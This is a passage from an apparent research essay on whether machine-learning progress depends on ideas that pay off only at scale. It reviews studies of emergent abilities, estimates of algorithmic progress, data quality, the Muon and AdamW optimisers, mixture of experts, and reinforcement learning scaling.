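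*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) gives an example of a hidden trend. Models scored near zero on its puzzles until training compute reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and then scores rose steeply. Yet a line fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step of the puzzles. The prediction failed only at the final step, perhaps because errors had accumulated.

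Scoring does not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous measures, including the probability a model assigns to the right answer, and still found that improvement began only once the training loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models with the same data and hyperparameters could show either a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on their random starting point. It proposes that the probability of learning a skill can rise smoothly with scale even if each model either learns the skill or does not.

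In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed tiny for part of training and then rose sharply. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. The sharp rise came when the network learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the rise recovered most of the improvement.

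Both sides of the original dispute were partly right, because all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates many jumps but some abilities do appear abruptly during training. The two effects can occur together, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a sharp rise in a score is not enough to tell them apart. For someone testing ideas, the more useful discovery is that luck affects whether a model learns a skill. If a small model has a 20% chance of learning a skill, one run will probably show nothing, but ten runs will probably include at least one success. Researchers can then track how the share of successful runs changes with model size.

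### Must some ideas be tested at scale?

These mechanisms support an argument that compute limits progress more than ideas do:

1. Some ideas are valuable in frontier models but look useless or harmful in cheap tests.
2. A laboratory that judges ideas by their results in cheap tests will reject them.
3. Nothing else that it can measure in small models, including the trend across several small sizes, separates these ideas from the many that are simply bad.
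4. So it can find them only with large tests, of which it can afford few.

Crossing scaling curves and reinforcement learning make it credible that some ideas fail in small tests but work at large scale, though they don't show how many such ideas exist or how valuable they are. A laboratory that looks only at the result of each small test will reject these ideas. The weak step in the argument is the claim that small models offer no other clue that an idea would work at large scale.

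In the crossing example, the new method's disadvantage shrinks from 5% to 2.6% to 0.3% as compute rises from 1 to 10 to 100, so a laboratory that plotted the gap would expect the crossover. Training both methods at those three sizes takes 222 units of compute, about 2% of a single run at x = 10,000.

Measurement noise makes the forecast much less certain. Suppose the laboratory has only the runs at x = 1 and x = 10, and its estimate of the second gap is off by one percentage point. It would expect the crossover near x = 30 or near x = 4,300, depending on the direction of the error, when the true value is about 130. Xiao's forecast for the package of three changes was off by a similar factor. It used curves fitted to runs of up to 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which correctly predicted a crossover but placed it at 4–5 × 10^21 FLOP, more than ten times the actual value.

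Developers have made far better forecasts than this. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 67-billion-parameter model whose performance its developers predicted accurately from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. But predicting which of two methods will do better is harder than predicting how one will do, because a 1% error, though small in a forecast of loss, can exceed the entire difference between the methods. *Predictable Scaling* (2026), from Meta, therefore predicts the gap between candidate designs directly, though for recommendation systems rather than language models.

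Extrapolating trends may also add little to a simple ranking. *DataDecide* (2025) compared ways of choosing training data and found that eight methods of extrapolating from several small model sizes were no more efficient than ranking the candidates at one small size. The ranking was usually right, even though a ranking at one size cannot show whether the order will change at a larger one. The fitted curves often crossed, but real crossovers were hard to tell from noise.

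Lourie and colleagues give the best evidence that careful small experiments can show what happens at larger scale. Transformers contain normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network within a suitable range. The original design put these steps after each main calculation (post-norm), while most later models put them before it (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, whose advantage is greatest in deep, expensive models. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer by training about 1,500 models with different settings, each with between 4 million and 134 million parameters. Together, these runs cost roughly as much as five runs of a billion-parameter model.

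Even so, their forecast for much larger models depended on an assumption about E, the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The fitted curves keep pre-norm ahead if both designs have the same E, but eventually put post-norm ahead if each design can have its own. The researchers preferred pre-norm because it did better within the range they had tested and was easier to tune. They also already knew the accepted answer, which a laboratory testing a new idea would not know.

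When an idea needs an ability that small models lack, a laboratory can test for that ability directly. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed by looking at the model before reinforcement learning. A laboratory can measure how often models of several sizes solve a problem, then estimate how large a model must be to produce enough successes to learn from. It may also be able to reduce the size needed. With four or eight times the usual training budget, 15 of 20 runs in the puzzle experiment learned a behaviour that no run had learned before. Rewards for partial progress can distinguish between attempts that all fail. A small model that specialises in mathematics can stand in for a large general one.

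These remedies do not always work. *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalls on problems the model almost never solves, even in many attempts, and that larger batches and longer training do not help. The puzzle researchers could calculate the exact values of tiny probabilities because they knew which action the model had to discover, but nobody can do that for a strategy they have not thought of.

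The claim that small models offer no clue is most convincing when researchers do not know what to look for. If they suspect that windowed attention fails on long texts, they can test it there, but they will not test for a weakness nobody has imagined. Sun writes that discovering the real problems "is often far harder than solving them". König and colleagues add that experiments on small models alone cannot establish whether their results carry over to large ones, so checking requires a larger experiment.

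The larger experiment has to be large enough for the necessary ability or problem to appear, or for the trend to become clear, but it need not be a frontier training run. Researchers can work up to that size with a scaling ladder, a series of training runs of increasing size. Xiao estimates that evaluating one idea this way may take days or even weeks, more than 100 chips and a group of researchers. If each idea took 100 chips for one week, the company in Patel's question to Sutskever, which has 50 promising ideas, would need 5,000 chips to test them all at once, or almost a year to test them one at a time on 100 chips.

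## How much past progress came from ideas that pay off only at scale?

Individual cases show that scale-dependent ideas exist, but not how much of the field's progress came from them. Several groups have tried to measure that share for language models, and their answers differ widely. Nobody has trained a model with the methods of 2012 and the compute of 2023, so each group has to make assumptions about how such a model would perform.

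### An estimate that left scale out

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which better methods make every parameter and every token count for more as the years pass:

L = E + A/(N · e^(gt))^a + B/(D · e^(ht))^b

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the rates at which methods improve. On this model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 14 months. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as using 22,000 times as much compute. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

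The formula applies the same multiplier for a year of progress to tiny models and frontier models. Ho and colleagues called this doubtful, since recent ideas might do little in small models, and warned that nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000 times. They also tried two formulas whose exponents could change over time, which would let progress depend on scale. These predicted held-out results almost as well as the main formula, so the data could not show which was right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later estimate based on test scores, makes the same assumption and leaves testing it to future work, because the test would require frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute.

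Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out another weakness. How much compute a laboratory uses for a model may depend on the quality of its methods, which the data do not record. The fit can therefore attribute the effect of good methods to compute, or the reverse. Ho has since accepted, in Epoch AI's newsletter, that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated.

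### Looking for the ideas behind the 22,000

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT instead asked which ideas could together account for the factor of 22,000. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, tried several learning rates, and measured how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is poor, typically giving the right token a probability of about 0.5%.

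Most of the gains were small. Switching from post-norm to pre-norm, which moves the normalisation steps, had the same effect as using 1.87 times the compute. The equivalent figure was 1.67 times for replacing an older optimiser with AdamW, 1.44 times for rotary encoding, which encodes each token's position in the text, and 1.17 times for a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer). The choice of schedule for lowering the learning rate during training made less than 5% difference.

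The gains also shrank when combined. Multiplying the separate results predicted that reversing four of the changes at once would cut efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the researchers measured a factor of 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9. Their explanation is that an old component works worse in a modern model than it did alongside components of its own age, so putting it back alone exaggerates the value of its replacement. Combining the gains reported in separate papers would therefore overstate progress.

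They multiplied the 7.9 by estimates from other papers: 2 for mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of a network's parameters for each token), 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The product is 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the missing factor came from scale. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million, tuned the learning rate separately for each type, and fitted curves to the results. Reducible loss fell as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs, −0.089 for transformers with the components of 2017, and −0.093 for modern transformers. Switching from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent much more than several years of improvements to the transformer did.

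On these curves, every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the 2017 transformer's multiplier over the LSTM. The multiplier is about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and about 30 at 10^17, near the top of the range the researchers tested with LSTMs. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a frontier budget in 2023, it reaches about 1,300.

Part of that 1,300 comes from a different idea, Chinchilla's rebalancing of network size and training text. The transformers in the experiment trained on plenty of text for their size, whereas before Chinchilla, labs followed earlier advice to put most extra compute into larger networks. The researchers therefore calculated how much more compute that advice would have required at 2023 scale, and counted the difference as the gain from rebalancing.

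| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% | Curves fitted to small models |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% | Calculation from the Chinchilla formula |
| Newer components and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% | Small experiments and other papers |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% | |

The shares are calculated from logarithms, which add up when the multipliers are multiplied together. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The combined multiplier is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data, tokenisation or many small innovations might explain the gap.

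These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the LSTM curve has to be extended across five orders of magnitude, which Ho called "heroically extrapolating". If the true gap between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. In either case, the two scale-dependent changes make up most of the total.

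Other choices could make the result too high or too low. Few researchers have studied how to train large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap with transformers. But the experiments used texts of only 128 tokens, and transformers probably have a larger advantage on longer texts. The rebalancing figure uses the original Chinchilla constants, and the corrected constants would lower it from 3.7 to about 2.4.

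Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's value from their collection of models as a multiplier of only 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. Their method assumed that transformers lower reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale. If the advantage grows with compute, their fit would include that growth in general yearly progress, because compute also grows every year.

### Measured progress without new ideas

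Suppose a laboratory switched to transformers, then quadrupled its training compute every year without changing anything else. According to the fitted curves, its advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 58% a year, even though its methods would be no better than the year before.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. Even a well-measured, steady rate of past progress therefore does not show that laboratories kept finding better methods. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. He guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, total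 less than a factor of ten.

The rate also depends on how fast compute grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper to estimate the gain from 2017 to 2025. Along the actual path of frontier compute, the gain is 21,400-fold, or a doubling about every 7 months. If every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months, and even that would have come mostly from the switch to transformers. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring from better chips.

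With frozen compute, the field might have progressed further than that, because researchers might have looked for other ideas. The historical record can't show what they would have found.

Comparisons of released models have a similar problem. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold at the frontier, while methods shared across the field improved by a factor of 7.5. But they assume that extra compute has the same effect whatever method a developer uses. If newer methods make better use of large amounts of compute, the analysis counts some of their benefit as scaling. So although the finding is strong evidence that frontier progress needed compute,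 it does little to show that few ideas were needed.

### Sorting ideas by how they scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) classes an advance as compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and as compute-dependent if it does little or even harm at low compute but helps much more at high compute. The largest gains again came from the compute-dependent group. Based on published results, the paper estimates a multiplier of 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and about 5 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which it classes as compute-independent, have estimated multipliers of about 1.7 each.

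Some of these figures come from loose comparisons. The upper estimate for mixture of experts compares the chip time used to train DeepSeek-V3 with that used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The two models differed in many other ways and were trained on different chips. The researchers therefore ran their own tests, on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Change | Class | Multiplier at 50 million | Multiplier at 110 million |
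|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues take the first two rows as support for their classification, since both methods did better in the larger model. But neither method's multiplier exceeded 1, and two model sizes are too few to tell whether a multiplier that rose from 0.52 to 0.96 will keep rising to 5 or level off. The supposedly scale-independent changes lost much of their value as the model doubled in size, so they also depended on scale in this range.

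The tests have other weaknesses. Training lasted 50,000 steps, but the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge, and early gains can differ from final ones. Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when a finished model generates text, which a training test cannot measure. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent, because both compute-dependent methods finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a multiplier of at least 1 under the study's own definition.

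### Better data as the explanation

None of these experiments varied the training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued that better training text is the main cause of algorithmic progress. He considers Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, practically identical in design and training method to Llama 2 from 2023, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, generate text with other models, and pay experts to write examples of the tasks they want a model to do.

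Millidge admitted that he was arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. He also said that training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute could prove him wrong.

Ho came to a similar view in Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included. That would be a factor of a million over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he doubts the two designs differ enough to account for it. He thinks better data explains much of the progress and scale-dependent ideas much of the rest, though he is not sure the two together are enough. Capabilities also kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by ideas that gain from scale.

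His most striking example is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can explain why small models have improved so quickly, but it explains much less about progress at the frontier, where there may be no larger model to learn from.

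Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of Millidge's experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data were worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of improvements in recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase.

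The newest recipe on the newest data improved on the oldest pair by about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year. If the gains above had multiplied, the improvement would have been 44 times. Ho and colleagues' rate would give several hundred times over the same period.

Patel and Han suspect that small tests overstate the benefit of better data. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb it and still gain from the useful parts. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Many changes to training recipes keep large runs stable or make long texts practical to process, and neither benefit shows up at 10^19 FLOP. But the experiment could also understate the benefit of better data, because it left out expert-written and model-generated text, which Millidge thinks matter a great deal.

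A different set of tests could also change how the datasets rank. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes research papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than an older set of web pages linked from Reddit, probably because the tests used reward knowledge of ordinary web prose.

Other evidence confirms that small models have improved a great deal, and growing compute cannot explain this improvement. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold in about two years, long after the switch from LSTMs. They also found that models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, which suggests that some of the gain comes from specialising in what the test measures.

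*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Byrnes compares training costs instead. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes guesses that this saving is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from faster code. Only the total is measured, but the breakdown shows how a large fall in cost can come from several sources that a FLOP count would miss.

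### Would small tests have missed these ideas?

An idea whose benefit grows with scale can still look good in a small test. In the MIT experiments, the transformer already made training about six times more compute-efficient at 10^15 FLOP, which one modern chip can perform in seconds. A lab that relied on that test would have adopted the transformer but badly underestimated its value.

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer's sixfold gain in tiny models makes up about 22% of the total of 3,360, and the growth of that gain with compute makes up another 50%. So about half of the measured progress came from using more compute on an idea whose advantage a small test could already have shown. Methods would have improved less without scaling, but this doesn't show that laboratories needed large experiments to find the transformer. However, Ho and colleagues cite work on speech recognition in which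 LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale.

Rebalancing is a better example of an idea that pays off only at scale. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues used gives it a multiplier of about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2 at 10^20 and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. Comparing the two policies at 10^19 FLOP would have shown no difference. Byrnes suggests this is partly why the field took until 2022 to correct the mistake, and that researchers found the mistake fairly soon after it began to matter. Rebalancing accounts for 16% of the gain on the MIT figures, or about 11% with the corrected constants.

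These shares all describe initial training on text, mostly before 2024. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Forethought thinks these methods probably also gain from scale, but nobody has measured their multiplier across a wide range of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

The estimates also count only ideas that researchers kept. If someone tried a method on a small model in 2018, found that it did worse than the standard one and dropped it, the estimates leave it out, even if it would have improved a frontier model as much as ten times the compute would. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such methods exist. Finding them would mean retesting rejected ideas with more compute.

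## Which methods gained with scale, and which faded?

The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM is the best-measured case of a method that gains with scale, but laboratories settled that choice years ago. They are still deciding on optimisers, mixture-of-experts designs, reinforcement learning for reasoning, and which training habits to keep from smaller models. Researchers have compared methods in each of these areas at more than one scale, and the results often depend on how well they tuned the older method.

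### Muon against AdamW

For about a decade, most developers trained language models with the optimiser AdamW or its predecessor Adam. AdamW scales each parameter's update separately, based on the size of that parameter's recent gradients. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It averages recent gradients, then replaces the result with the nearest matrix that has equal strength in every direction. This prevents a few strong directions from dominating each update, which would make the network learn slowly in the others. Muon requires extra matrix multiplication at every step.

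Inventors of new optimisers often claimed to halve the training a model needs. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times as much text as Chinchilla's ratio prescribes. They tuned each optimiser one setting at a time until no change improved it. They found that the usual AdamW baseline was weak. Many earlier papers had copied a recipe from GPT-3, and changing only its learning rate let AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model twice as fast.

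No alternative had a multiplier above about 1.4 against the tuned AdamW. For Muon and similar optimisers, the multiplier fell from 1.4 in the smallest models to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. According to a curve fitted to 16 runs, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The researchers also found that loss curves can cross several times late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a lab that stops its comparisons early may choose the wrong optimiser.

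Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, used networks of the same widths and depths but found that Muon's multiplier stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser thoroughly on the smallest model, then used scaling rules to set the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, for the larger ones. When they kept both settings constant instead, Muon's advantage quickly vanished. Even a scaling rule that works well for AdamW cut Muon's multiplier to below 1.1 in the largest model.

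Weight decay is a likely reason for the disagreement. Wen and colleagues concluded that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning as models grew, so they kept its weight decay at one value. At 1.2 billion parameters, they ran a full search only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues found that weight decay should fall in inverse proportion to the network's width. Small errors matter because loss falls so slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can change the estimated compute by 40%. On the same assumption, multipliers of 1.4 and 1.1 differ by only about 1.2% in loss.

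Several of the researchers who first reported the decline later found a way to reduce it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shrinking gain to training with constant weight decay. Its method, Hyperball, removes weight decay from most of the network and fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.3 over AdamW, compared with about 1.1 for ordinary Muon. The best learning rate also changed much less as networks grew, which makes it easier to tune on small models. *Puro-2B* (2026), a low-budget training project, estimated that Hyperball gave a multiplier of 1.19 over ordinary Muon on models of 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters. But the calculation assumed the same multiplier at every size, so it cannot show whether the gain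 grows or shrinks with scale.

Muon's advantage should last at much larger scales if its loss curve is at least as steep as AdamW's. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) found nearly identical slopes on mixture-of-experts models, with a multiplier of 1.55 for Muon. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) studied a much simpler mathematical model in which only the last layer learns. In that model, loss scaled as model size to the power −0.31 for a Muon-like rule and −0.16 for an AdamW-like one, so the advantage would keep growing. Ramani and Jain call it an open question whether this carries over to large language models.

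### Muon in larger runs

Nvidia has published much larger tests. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) compared the optimisers on two models, one with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion for each token, and one with 72 billion that uses 8 billion. The smaller model trained on 3 trillion tokens, which took roughly 40 times the compute of Wen and colleagues' largest run. Muon reached a lower training loss with both models.

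Test scores were less clear. When the 30-billion-parameter model used the same batch size (the amount of text per update) with both optimisers, Muon averaged 82.5 on mathematics and AdamW 79.7, but they tied at 62.2 on coding. In the larger model, Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's and scored higher on coding (63.5 to 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 to 84.0). The researchers chose learning rates that made the optimisers' updates equally large on average, rather than tuning the rate for each optimiser, so the comparison may have favoured either one.

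Part of Muon's value in these runs comes from how well it handles very large batches, which small experiments rarely use. Large laboratories want big batches because they let more chips work in parallel. Nvidia's standard batch held 25 million tokens, about 200 times as many as Qiu and colleagues used. Khona and colleagues report that models trained with AdamW learn less from each token when batches become very large, while Muon stays efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Qiu and colleagues therefore regard their multiplier of 1.4 as a lower bound.

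The closest test of the prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW by 7 billion parameters is in a blog post, *AdamW or Muon?*. The researcher lucaslingle trained models of 4.7 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, close to Chinchilla's ratio, and gave both optimisers roughly equal training time. Muon won by what lucaslingle calls a respectable margin. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball also finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. The prediction therefore looks wrong. But researchers didn't tune both optimisers as carefully in any of these larger tests as they did in the small ones, so the multiplier at frontier scale remains uncertain.

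Researchers have mostly measured the results so far in tokens or arithmetic, and Muon looks worse when they measure hours. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps at all four sizes, but AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner because each step was faster. In the small models of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon's calculations took more than half the training time, so AdamW made more progress per hour on language. Wen and colleagues put the overhead at under 10% with well-written code. Larger batches also reduce the overhead's share of training time, because the optimiser does the same work per step however much text the step covers.

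Nvidia's tests of SOAP, another optimiser that works on whole matrices, show that a shortcut in the code can make a good method fail at scale, and so lead a laboratory to reject it. To save time, the standard code recomputes part of its calculation only every ten steps or so, from slightly outdated gradients. In a 621-million-parameter model, this caused oscillations that died away, but at 8 billion parameters the training run diverged and ended up much worse than AdamW. When the researchers recomputed at every step and included the current gradient, SOAP matched Muon.

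Developers have adopted the Muon optimiser. In September 2025, Wen and colleagues could name only one notable model trained with a new optimiser, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. By August 2026, *On MUON optimization* (2026) reported that Muon and its variants were heavily overrepresented among the highest-scoring models whose developers disclose their optimiser. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses Muon for most of its model because the model learns faster and more stably with it. This adoption suggests that Muon did better than the alternatives in private tests, but it doesn't show by how much.

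### A tuning error and a real gain in the same method

Poor tuning can exaggerate an idea's benefit even when that benefit is real and grows with scale. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a variant of Muon that reduces weight decay as the learning rate falls. In the smallest model, the variant appeared to have a multiplier of 1.52 with shared settings, but the multiplier was 1.03 after careful tuning of both methods. Xin repeated the comparison at two larger sizes, measuring loss in bits per byte of text.

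| Parameters used per token | Gain with shared settings | Gain after tuning both | Share that survived tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

With shared settings, the idea's gain appears to shrink as models grow, but after tuning it increases. The shared settings were a poor fit for ordinary Muon in the smallest model and a better fit in the larger ones, so the gain shrank mostly because the tuning error did. Xin also tried to predict the largest model's best settings from the two smaller models, but the predicted settings worsened results by up to 0.002 bits per byte, about 40% of the gain Xin was trying to measure.

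The evidence that the gain grows is weak. All three models are tiny, and Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes, where some of the best settings appeared to lie outside the range tested. The reversal still matters for reading other studies, where an apparent decline with scale may come from the baseline.

### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that chooses 8 of 512 experts in every second layer, and so uses about 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. This design lets a model store more knowledge without doing more arithmetic per token. A sparser model uses a smaller share of its experts for each token.

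The MIT estimate in the previous section gave mixture of experts a fixed multiplier of 2 over ordinary, dense transformers. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the multiplier rises with both sparsity and compute. The researchers fitted a formula to designs with multipliers below 6, and it accurately predicted the results of better designs left out of the fit. The formula predicts a multiplier above 7 for a run of 10^22 FLOP in which each token uses 3.1% of the experts.

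Other groups also found that sparser models do better. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that raising sparsity from 50% to 98% lowered the best achievable loss at all five compute budgets tested. At higher sparsity, the best design had more total parameters but used fewer per token. Microsoft trained a scaling ladder at each of three sparsity levels, using 8 experts per token out of 256, 512 or 1,024. Compared with 256 experts, 512 gave a multiplier of roughly 1.2 and 1,024 gave roughly 1.35. Microsoft still chose 512, to keep training and serving efficient.

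It is less certain that the advantage keeps growing with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives theoretical loss curves whose slopes match those of dense networks, when counting only the parameters used for each token. In that theory, extra experts mostly shift the curve without making it steeper. The theory also includes a penalty for learning which expert should handle each token, which can make a mixture of experts perform worse than a dense model in small runs and better in larger ones.

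Most of these comparisons count FLOP, which favours sparse models. A FLOP count leaves out the memory needed to hold all the experts, including those a token does not use, and the data that chips must exchange to send each token to the right ones. Microsoft measured this effect by comparing its own layout with a common alternative that puts experts in every layer. On models using 365 million to 2.6 billion parameters per token, the alternative had a multiplier of 1.03 in FLOP but only 0.82 in training time.

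### Reinforcement learning and distillation

DeepSeek compared two ways to make a 32-billion-parameter model better at reasoning. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model practised on problems, and the other was distillation, in which it learned from the answers of the full 671-billion-parameter R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 47.0% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, and did better on every other benchmark in the comparison. The developers concluded that training small models directly with reinforcement learning takes enormous compute and may still not match distillation.

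The teacher had acquired its own reasoning skill largely through reinforcement learning, so this experiment alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the worse method. The developers therefore expected that going beyond existing models would still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Like the DistilBERT figure, the comparison also doesn't count the teacher's training. And the directly trained model was not a hard baseline to beat, since the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier outscored it.

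*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) offers an explanation for the gap. It compared models by how many problems they could solve at least once in up to 256 attempts. At 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Distillation added new ways of reasoning from the teacher, so the model could solve more problems. This fits the earlier point that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to learn from, and larger models succeed more often.

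The most systematic study of scale in reinforcement learning is Khatri and colleagues' *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Performance in reinforcement learning has a ceiling, since a model cannot solve more than 100% of its problems, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the model's score after using an amount C of compute, and R0 is its starting score. A is the ceiling the score approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

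A recipe with a higher ceiling can perform worse at first. Suppose two recipes start at 20% and both have B = 1. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its gain in 1,000 chip-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 70% but takes 4,000 chip-hours to make half its gain.

| Chip-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 45% |
| 16,000 | 58% | 60% |
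| 64,000 | 59% | 67% |

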